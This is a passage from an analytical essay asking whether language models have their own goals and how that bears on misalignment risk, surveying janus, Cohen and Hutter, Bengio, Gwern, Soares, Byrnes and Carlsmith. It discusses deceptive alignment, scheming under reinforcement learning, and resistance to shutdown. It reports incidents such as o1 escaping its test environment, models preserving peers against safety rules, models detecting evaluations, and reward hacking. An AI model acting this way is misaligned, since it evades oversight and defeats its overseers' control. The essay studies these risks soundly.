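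The earlier tokens, $x_{<t}$, come from an existing file. Suppose the file contains the sentence "The ship sank in the harbour", and after "The ship" the network gives "sailed" a probability of 90%. This raises the loss, because the next word is "sank". But for its next prediction the network receives "The ship sank", whatever it predicted before. In the formula, every $x$ is a constant and only $p$ depends on the parameters. The network can therefore lower its loss by predicting the text better, but not by changing the text.

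Trying to steer the text would even make the loss worse. Suppose half the documents continue with word A and then become very easy to predict, while the other half continue with word B and become very hard. A system that wanted an easy time later would favour A. But the average loss for this word is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(A) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(B)$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are one half. Raising $p(A)$ to 0.9 increases it to 1.20. Nothing makes up for the increase, because half the documents still continue with B and the network still has to predict them.

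Pretraining is *consequence-blind*, meaning that it gives a model no credit for the effects its outputs have on what happens later. It does reward preparation, because a transformer reuses calculations from earlier positions when it makes later predictions. For example, working out early in a detective story who the murderer might be can improve its later predictions. But this only helps the model predict text it was going to receive anyway.

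*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, uses this point to explain why the usual pressure towards instrumental convergence is missing. If a language model were an agent that wanted to predict text well, we should expect it to make text more predictable, improve itself when it could and resist being shut down. These behaviours would help it predict text only through their later effects. Pretraining doesn't reward later effects, so it creates no pressure to develop these behaviours.

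However, a lack of pressure towards goals doesn't prove that a pretrained network has none. A process that pursues goals might still form inside it, perhaps because it happened to help with prediction, and janus leaves this possibility open. The derivation also stops applying once reinforcement learning begins, because the model is then rewarded based on the consequences of its own outputs.

### A predictor can still play a character

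A network with no goals of its own can be very good at predicting people who have them. Given a prompt about a smuggler who must get radioactive cargo across several borders, GPT-3 would produce a plan for whom to bribe and how to get a visa. *Simulators* therefore distinguishes the *simulator* (the network) from the *simulacra* (the characters and events in the text it produces).

The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but don't share the person's goals. In the same way, one network can portray both a smuggler and a customs officer, and it will portray either of them failing if the story would probably go that way. janus calls the general idea the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system built only to predict can portray agents with any goals.

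This offers less protection than it may seem to. When people use a language model, software adds each new token to the prompt, so the model's outputs do affect what comes next. If someone also connects the model to a bank account, the smuggler's plan for a bribe can become a real payment. It makes little difference to anyone harmed whether the network wanted this outcome or was portraying someone who did. Still, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* rates the risk of misalignment as mild to moderate for simulators, compared with high for agents.

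The characters also come largely from human writing, and people want to stay alive, gain influence and protect their friends. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating these drives could explain some of the misaligned behaviour in current models, especially behaviour that doesn't help with the user's goal. The paper's example is *peer preservation*, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This explanation is plausible but hard to test on models that were also trained with reinforcement learning.

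janus was writing about models whose characters could vanish as soon as the scene changed. Companies have since trained their models to play one character, a helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. If that character has an unwanted goal, it will turn up far more often than a smuggler in a single story.

### Is it safe to imitate people?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a reason to trust an AI system that imitates human behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people badly. So the better the training makes a system imitate people, the less likely such a catastrophe becomes.

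Most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter consider involve a goal-seeking process hidden inside the imitator. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that really good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. Cohen and Hutter interpret this to mean that whatever makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and that it could achieve almost any goal better by taking over the world first.

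Cohen and Hutter reply that the hidden process would have no reason to think it could affect the world. In all its experience, its choices have changed only a brief calculation inside a computer. The belief that its choices do nothing else explains the evidence as well as the belief that they could also influence events on Earth, and it is simpler.

A subtler possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which the hidden process might imitate people faithfully during training, so that gradient descent doesn't change it, and then pursue its own aims after the model's release. Cohen and Hutter point out that some part of the network would have to do the imitating. During training, the hidden process's only useful job would be to approve that part's output, which is trivial. They therefore expect training to repurpose its parameters for something more useful. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive,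 because it depends on the design of the network.

They also consider a model continuing a story about an AI taking over the world. The human author of such a story wouldn't know how to do this, so a faithful imitation wouldn't contain a plan that works.

The best objection comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen wrote with Bengio and colleagues. The paper notes that a language model learns to imitate all kinds of people, including some who are far from benevolent. The model could also work faster than any of them, use specialized software to search through plans, and run as millions of copies that share information. No human has ever controlled the world, but this may be due as much to our limitations, such as being unable to copy ourselves, as to our character.

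Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only imitation, which in a language model means pretraining and the fine-tuning on example answers that usually follows. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods are much more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. The group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wasn't a close imitation of anyone. So even if Cohen and Hutter are right about imitation, their argument may have little bearing on the most capable current systems.

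### Goals written in plain English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, writing when GPT-4 was new, argue that agents can be fairly safe too, if developers build them around language models. They use the term *language agent* for a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. In one experiment, researchers put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for election and spent the day asking other residents for their votes.

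Giving an agent a written goal avoids some well-known failures of reinforcement learning. Researchers trying to teach an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick upside down. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests with keys, learned to collect keys it didn't need. A language agent can be told to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and its underlying model interprets that as stacking them, not turning one over. People can also find any dangerous plans the agent makes in its file.

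Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this should lower the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by roughly a factor of ten. They start from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the path to catastrophe into steps. The table shows the four steps that follow the development of human-level AI, with two examples of how language agents might change the numbers. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

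| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

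The large reductions cut the risk by a factor of about 200 and the modest ones by a factor of about five, with the headline figure of ten between them. All these numbers depend on how much we think written goals help and how many future systems we expect to be language agents, so the arithmetic illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it.

An obvious problem is that the model may not pursue the goal in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own goals. They reply that the model wouldn't know its outputs were controlling an agent. Its parameters also wouldn't change during use, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

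It is no longer safe to assume that a model knows nothing about its situation. Companies that build coding agents tell the models which tools they can use and train them to use those tools. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

Readable plans help only if they reflect what the model is doing. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues hinted at an answer in the prompt, and language models sometimes wrote reasoning that supported that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini found no such errors when they tried similar prompts on GPT-4, but this was a small check on one model.

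Their argument concerns the whole program around a model, not just pretraining, but it relies on pretraining for the common sense that makes a written instruction safe to follow. They contrast language agents with reinforcement learning agents, and expect developers to put more into reinforcement learning if language agents perform worse. Current coding agents combine the two, taking instructions in plain English but interpreting them with a model shaped by reinforcement learning.

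### Designing the goals out

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning like LeCun, doesn't think today's methods reliably produce AI without goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argue that such systems are possible but that someone has to design them. They call their proposal *Scientist AI*.

They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and the range of actions open to a system. A system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes the two. For example, a program that sorts images purely by what the data support has no goal, but one that gives double weight to one category does.

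By this test, a pretrained language model isn't goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues say that instruction training and human feedback typically make it goal-directed, and that a goal in the prompt can produce goal-directed behaviour even without that training. They still don't want to build on a pretrained model, because it has learned to imitate people and may have picked up their drives.

Scientist AI would estimate what is true instead of predicting what people would write. If an article contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the training data would record only that someone wrote it. Whether the sentence is true would be a separate unknown, which might help explain why the author wrote it. The system would consider many theories of the world and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

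$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{theory}) \, P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$$

The first factor on the right is larger for shorter theories, halving with each extra bit of description. A hidden agenda that adds 10 bits to a theory therefore makes that theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset. An agenda elaborate enough to be dangerous would probably need far more than 10 bits.

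The 2026 paper adds a stricter version of consequence-blindness, called *consequence-invariant training*. The data must stay fixed during a training run, as in ordinary pretraining, and developers must not choose between versions of the model based on what happens after people start using them. A company that pretrained several models and kept the one its users liked best would break this rule, even if every step of gradient descent had been consequence-blind.

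The resulting *Predictor* could still forecast the effects of actions, which would make it useful as a check on agents. In *AI Safety*'s example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the probability of various harms, and ordinary software would block the patch if the estimates were too high.

Even an honest predictor might influence events. Suppose forecasting a bank's failure would cause it by leading customers to withdraw their money, while forecasting its survival would keep them calm. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the newer design, when several forecasts would fulfil themselves, separate software chooses among them using rules that people can inspect.

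They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Before any training, we group all possible Predictors by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply the share within a group. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

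Those numbers are invented, and the bound's usefulness depends on the real values. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards harmful effects. But a single hidden planner could coordinate thousands of wrong answers, so we can't treat the errors as independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden planner's errors would have to show up in the training loss or in the system's written explanations, but they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

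Much of the engineering remains to be done. For instance, the paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who said what, but gives no finished algorithm. The bound also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Anyone with unrestricted access could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say preventing it will take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

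## Whether high competence requires goals

Bengio and colleagues worry that people will turn their Predictor into an agent. Some writers think this problem affects every proposal for highly capable AI without goals, because a system good enough at difficult work will end up pursuing goals. If they are right, AI systems will lack goals only while their capabilities are limited, so nobody can accept the agency-level critique for long while rejecting the capability-level one.

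The economic argument that high competence requires goals is that people will build agents because agents are more useful and learn better. This is a forecast about what companies will do, so a law or a change in demand could make it false. The conceptual argument is that finishing a long task full of obstacles already amounts to steering towards an outcome, whatever goes on inside the system. No law could change that, but this argument may be less informative about danger.

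### Why people turn tools into agents

The best-known economic argument is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016. Gwern was answering Karnofsky's proposal for AI that gives advice and leaves the decisions to people.

One problem with that proposal is speed. Suppose a person's checks take up a share $h$ of the time a process needs, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster. The whole process then becomes

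$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

times faster. If the checks take half the time, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however good the AI gets. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much speeding up one part of a process can help. As the AI improves, its owner gains more and more by removing the person. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete to trade a tiny fraction of a second sooner and can't afford to have many people approving decisions.

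The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", people play in partnership with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from mistakes by the human opponent, some as trivial as a misclick.

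Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. Even a system that only answers questions can benefit from choosing which data to study, how long to think and what to look up. Statisticians know a simple version of this. If researchers analyse a trial's results as they arrive, they can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a trial of fixed size would need. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool: if acting doesn't help, the agent can do nothing but give advice. (The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.)

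The economic forecast has held up well. Chatbots came first, as Karnofsky might have expected, but companies began selling agents as soon as their models could do the work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, lists some of the companies' announcements about agents. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticized under an earlier name.

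The argument about intelligence is weaker, because Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. Transformers make such choices constantly, but they learn to do so in pretraining, which doesn't reward them for changing anything outside the network. So a system can be very good at directing its own thinking without having a goal for the world outside it.

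People can want agents without wanting them to have goals of their own. A company that buys a coding agent wants it to fix its bugs, and an agent that pursued only the goals it was given would meet that need. The economic argument gives good reason to expect competent agents, but whether they will be misaligned depends on how people train them.

### Steering past obstacles

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) makes the conceptual argument in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much, and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

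Soares defines "wanting" by observable behaviour. A system wants an outcome in this *behaviourist* sense if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about whether such a system has feelings or how it works.

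Long tasks may not require wanting in this sense, since a system could perhaps write out a complete plan and leave people to follow it. Soares argues that for hard tasks the plan would be far too big. If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan that covers the next ten replies needs $30^{10}$ branches, or about 590 trillion. A series of biology experiments would be even harder to plan this way, because the plan would have to state what a biologist would conclude from every possible result, including any new theory the result might suggest.

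Reasoning about the one result that actually arrives takes much less work than planning for every possible result in advance. On a hard enough task, then, a system that only gives advice will either fail, recommend running a second system that reasons as events unfold, or ask for each new observation and recommend one step at a time. If the project succeeds, either the adviser or the second system has been steering it throughout.

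This is convincing as an account of competence, and it fits what has happened since 2023. Models have become much better at long tasks, largely by getting better at noticing when something has gone wrong and trying another approach. In a later review of the post, Byrnes describes a "duality" in how people react to AI not pursuing long-term goals by itself. Investors complain about this, while people worried about safety are relieved. Building AI that does pursue such goals would solve the investors' problem but also remove the reason for relief.

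However, Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, objected in the comments on Soares's post that wanting in Soares's sense may not be dangerous. If you ask a good planner how to get as much as possible of X, it will propose ways to get X and adapt them when obstacles appear. If you then ask about Y, it will do the same for Y. By Soares's definition it wanted X and then wanted Y, but you chose both. The usual arguments for catastrophe assume that people can't control or test what an AI system wants. Christiano thinks Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because it switches between these two meanings of "want".

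Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that we should first ask whether the ability to do long tasks comes with wanting, and only then whether people will be able to see and choose what the systems want. This saves Soares's claim, but it also makes the claim compatible with the agency-level critique. That critique concerns a system's *own* goals, and a goal that changes whenever the user types a new prompt hardly counts as the system's own.

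Most of the danger comes from a second claim, which Soares admits he supports with even less argument. He thinks that what a system ends up wanting probably won't be exactly what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, and they eventually invented birth control. An AI system could likewise end up with a mix of wants that were merely correlated with success in training. If it were also very good at removing obstacles, it would treat someone trying to shut it down as an obstacle too.

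This second claim is about how training shapes goals, and long tasks have no special role in it. Christiano accepts a similar claim. He expects a system that earns high reward in many different situations to want either reward or something that regularly accompanied it, and he expects this tendency to grow with general competence.

### Steering within a single task

A chess engine tries as hard as it can to win the current game but does nothing to arrange another. So a system can pursue a goal relentlessly within one task without having any wider aim. It's less clear whether people could use such systems for long, open-ended projects.

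Another commenter on Soares's post suggests how they might. Suppose that during a six-month project, a person reviews the AI's work every hour and rates how useful it looks for the project. Training on these ratings teaches the AI to take steps a reviewer will approve of, and never rewards it for how the project turns out. The AI would be like an employee who thinks only about pleasing the manager today, while the manager thinks about the next six months. Soares's argument shows that something has to keep steering, but here the people and software around the network do much of the steering.

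Performance may be worse as a result, since a reviewer won't always recognize a brilliant step. The commenter accepts this but thinks it's unclear how much worse it would be. He also warns that agents built from language models would lose some of their safety if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people and from human-designed software.

A system with a narrow aim may still use unrestrained methods. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The goal of finishing the task was enough to lead it to do this, without any lasting ambition. Longer tasks give a system more reason to exceed its intended limits, since it has more time to benefit from extra resources.

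In his review, Byrnes points out that a system could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity. If its desire for integrity were strong enough, the system would act on it whenever the two conflicted, as many people do. Soares's argument does not rule this out.

### Imitation or search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) gives his own argument that high competence will bring dangerous goals. He imagines an AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science, without any human help. A system that chose its actions at random would almost never do either, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

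One is imitation, in which the system has learned what a skilled person would do in many situations and does the same. The other is what he calls *consequentialism*, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do this.

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with made-up numbers for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof.

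| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining doubles the chance of success about 156 times, and the later stages double it only about eight more times. On this measure, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement, slightly less than the 99% that Byrnes suggests for language models in general. But those last eight doublings turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds. Later training could have an equally large effect on how a model behaves. If a pretrained model cheats once in a thousand attempts, the same increase would raise that rate to 30%. So even if nearly all of a model's ability comes from imitation, which researchers dispute, reinforcement learning could still determine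 what the model does with that ability.

Byrnes thinks the source of a system's ability matters because most people aren't ruthless, so a system that imitates them won't be ruthless by default. He thinks a consequentialist system will be, because it looks for whatever achieves its objective. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Byrnes fears similar behaviour in more powerful systems with more important objectives. If the objective is to make a person happy, the system might forcibly drug them. A system given the objective of not lying might instead aim not to get caught.

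He concludes that there are two ways things could go:

- Language models continue to rely on imitation. They never get far beyond what people have already worked out, so they never become superintelligent. Eventually researchers invent another kind of AI that does, and it relies on consequentialism.
- Someone finds a way for language models themselves to go far beyond human knowledge. The only way to do this is to make them rely on consequentialism too.

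Either way, superintelligence will be a ruthless goal-seeker unless researchers first discover how to prevent this. Byrnes expects the first outcome but says it hardly matters which one we get, because AI that could do everything human civilization has done would be so valuable that someone will eventually build it.

Byrnes is therefore a capability-level critic of language models who is more pessimistic about AI than most people who believe in them. He belongs to a group that considers even a 50% chance of human survival wildly optimistic. He and LeCun agree that language models won't be enough, but LeCun isn't worried about what comes next. They can agree on the first point and differ on the second because a claim that one method will fall short leaves open how dangerous its successor will be. LeCun's planning system and Sutton's reward-seeking agent are both the kind of AI that Byrnes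 fears. He has written separate posts arguing that LeCun's design and a proposal co-written by Sutton have unsolved alignment problems.

### Could an imitator make discoveries?

One objection to Byrnes's first branch is that people make discoveries, so a good enough imitation of people should make them too. A reader argued in the comments on Byrnes's post that because humans invented writing, an AI system that can't invent anything comparable must be imitating them badly.

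Byrnes answered by distinguishing what people know from how they learn, a distinction he develops in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose Joe spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe well both before and after that month, but can't imitate his learning process, at least not well enough to use it on a subject that nobody has written about.

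Byrnes's technical reason is that he doesn't think any practical transformer with frozen weights could keep improving the way another learning system would. Suppose a program learns to play the video game Breakout from scratch, improving over a million rounds of training. We train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to do with fixed weights what the program does by repeatedly changing its own. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could find the program's learning algorithm and run it.

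Byrnes also proposes training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail on tricky questions that go beyond the books, because the concepts build on one another (nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices) and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to work everything out before it writes the next token. No one has run this experiment.

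A commenter replied that the model could write notes. Once the model expresses a new idea in a clear sentence, it can read that sentence from its first layer onwards and build on it. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write the notes that help it most. Byrnes answered that the notes are just one more textbook, and the model still has to make sense of them afresh for every token.

The commenter is at least partly right, since GPT-6 Astra relied on its own notes to master the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. But a small video game has far fewer layers of interlocking ideas than linear algebra, so Byrnes could still be right about whole new fields.

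The commenter also doubted that this limit would matter much in practice. AI research already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left to find, so AI systems might automate it without inventing a new field. If so, language models could fail Byrnes's test and still bring about the superintelligence he expects to come from elsewhere.

Byrnes asks us to imagine millions of language models whose weights can change, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new data from outside. Humanity has been in roughly this position since the Stone Age, and it invented science and industry without anyone supplying the answers.

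To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which of their new ideas to learn from. If they trained on whatever they judged correct, Byrnes thinks their mistakes would build up until the process failed. They would need to test ideas against some standard of success, which would then act as their objective. After centuries of training towards that objective, little would remain of their human habits from pretraining. Language models that could keep making discoveries would therefore belong to Byrnes's second branch.

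### Which branch do the 2026 proofs support?

Byrnes's standard is the open-ended invention of new fields, each building on the last, without human help. The new mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026 therefore don't by themselves refute his first branch.

The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet that standard, because it was a single result and the agents had some human help. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. The proof therefore doesn't refute Byrnes's first branch, but that is partly because his standard is so hard to test, since it would mean waiting centuries to see what comes out of the box.

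The proof fits his second branch better. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked its agents' work with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Lean is a good example of the kind of standard that Byrnes says continued learning needs. In March, months before the Navier–Stokes result, a reader told Byrnes about another AI system that did mathematics, and Byrnes pointed out that it used Lean to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, while human mathematicians had managed without any such tool for most of history.

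It would help to know how much the later training added. One result that Byrnes says would give him pause is a feat that a pretrained model would have practically no chance of producing (he suggests $10^{-100}$), by a system that still wasn't ruthless. Even then, he would only "maybe" feel confused. The Navier–Stokes proof might be such a feat. But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents ran on a model that isn't available to the public, so outsiders can't compare it with its pretrained version.

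If the proof does belong to the second branch, it shows that a search for outcomes can lead to a major discovery even when the outcome is as narrow as a valid proof. Byrnes wouldn't object, since he is happy for ruthless consequentialists to play chess or design computer chips. He worries about systems with objectives that involve people and the wider world, where no program can check whether the result is what we wanted.

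### Does search have to be ruthless?

Several readers asked Byrnes how he knew that imitation and consequentialism were the only two explanations. He allows that ordinary programming can also produce impressive results, but doubts that it could lead to superintelligence. If there were another promising approach, he says, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a sensible guess, but it is weak evidence about technology that doesn't exist yet.

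A bigger problem is that the two explanations can combine. Humans have founded companies and invented sciences by searching for ways to get what they want, but most aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks evolution gave people social instincts that make them care about others, and he researches how to build something similar into AI. So he claims only that consequentialist systems will be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it.

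More optimistic readers think language models already have a substitute for those instincts. Pretraining gives them human-like habits, and developers can then train them to play a decent character. One commenter suggested continuing this character training for as long as a model keeps learning. Byrnes expects the objective to account for nearly 100% of the training eventually, but developers choose the proportion. If they always devoted one update in five to character, its share would stay at 20% however long training continued.

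However, 20% of the updates might have much less than 20% of the influence. Character training has to judge a model by its behaviour, and a capable model might learn to behave well only when someone could be checking. Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning won't favour honest systems over scheming ones, because a scheming system can do whatever an honest one does to earn reward and can also cheat when it's safe.

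Another commenter replied that pretending is harder than it looks, since people who only pretended to care about their friends would probably slip up and lose them. Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than friends watch each other, by examining its network and testing it in staged situations. Byrnes doubts this would work for long, because he expects capable systems to recognize staged situations and thinks that training a model against the bad thoughts developers find would teach it to hide them.

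Byrnes's argument shows that a scheming system could earn at least as much reward as an honest one, but not that training would turn an honest system into a scheming one. If a model starts out with decent habits from pretraining and rarely gets a chance to cheat unnoticed, reinforcement learning may do little to change them. The argument is much stronger for the AI that Byrnes expects to replace language models, because that AI would learn from reward from the start and have no human habits to preserve.

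## Which critique lowers misalignment risk, and by how much

People who accept the capability-level critique can still be pessimists, as Byrnes is. To estimate how much each critique should reassure us, we need to split an argument for catastrophe into steps and assign each a probability. We can then identify the step a critic rejects and recalculate the overall probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

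Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known argument of this kind. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took four of its numbers as their starting point.) It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability:* the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
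- *Agentic planning:* it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness:* its model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. For example, it could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith calls a system that is advanced, plans, and is strategically aware an *APS system*. AlphaGo isn't one, because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan only because the prompt asked for one isn't an APS system either, because it didn't choose the plan to advance any objective.

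The argument covers the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities up to that row.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
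| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the premises, so the 2021 figures are still the ones to use.

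The total is a rough estimate. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the chance is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. A long chain of premises can also make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a probability near 100% and find it hard to judge later premises as if the earlier ones had already come true. Comparisons between critics are more robust than the totals because most of these problems affect both sides.

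### What each critic would change

A capability-level critic will mainly dispute premise 1, and an agency-level critic premise 2. Premise 2 is about incentives, but Carlsmith uses that word broadly. He says there are incentives to make flammable tables if the only cheap way to make a table is out of flammable wood, even when customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. So premise 2 depends on what training methods produce as well as on what companies want.

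Carlsmith gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because groups of specialized systems, or networks that don't plan in the relevant sense, might do nearly all the useful work. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had very little of the broad understanding that driving seems to require. He still expects companies to want systems that plan, because many valuable tasks, from running experiments to selling products, involve choosing actions for their results.

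If one critic halves premise 1, from 65% to 32.5%, the total falls to 2.6%. If the other instead halves premise 2, from 80% to 40%, the total also falls to 2.6%. Halving any factor halves the product, so the multiplication alone gives no reason to think the agency-level critique matters more.

A difference appears when circumstances change. If a company showed that it could build an APS system at a reasonable price, premise 1 would become certain.

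| Critique accepted | Total while premise 1 is uncertain | Total once premise 1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Capability-level only | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Agency-level only | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Both | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The capability-level critique stops being a reason to lower estimates of misalignment risk just when dangerous systems become possible, while the agency-level critique remains one. This is the best reason to think that the agency-level critique bears more directly on misalignment. It remains relevant to people who are convinced that AI will be extremely competent, who are also the most likely to be worried.

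An estimate of 65% for premise 1 would be hard to defend today. OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hacked Hugging Face, and Carlsmith lists both scientific research and hacking among the tasks that bring power. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he writes that AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation that his argument requires. So we are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

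Premise 2 has also become more likely, now that companies are selling agents. An agency-level critic can accept this and still argue that the agents have no aims beyond the tasks people give them. Carlsmith's definition of planning is loose enough to include a system that plans only when given a task, so this critic would accept premises 1 and 2 and assign lower probabilities to premises 3 and 4. If the first two premises are certain, the combined probability is 9.9%. Halving the probabilities of both premises 3 and 4 would reduce it to 2.5%.

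### Why a limit on one method is weak protection

Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability is lower than human-level competence at every task. He chose it to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. Such a system might be unable to learn on the job, as Sutton and Javed complain, or to do housework, but still hack or persuade better than any human. The capability-level critique could therefore be entirely correct and premise 1 could still be true.

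Premise 1 also allows for any method that anyone invents before 2070, while the capability-level critique concerns only the current ones. Let $q$ be the probability that current methods lead to APS systems, and $r$ the probability that some other method does so by 2070 if they don't. The probability of premise 1 is then

$$q + (1-q)\,r$$

If a critic is certain that current methods will fail, so $q$ is zero, but gives other methods an even chance, Premise 1 falls only from 65% to 50%, and the total risk only from 5.1% to 4.0%. Certainty that language models will fail therefore removes about a fifth of the risk. To halve it, the critic would also have to give other methods less than a one in three chance of success over several decades.

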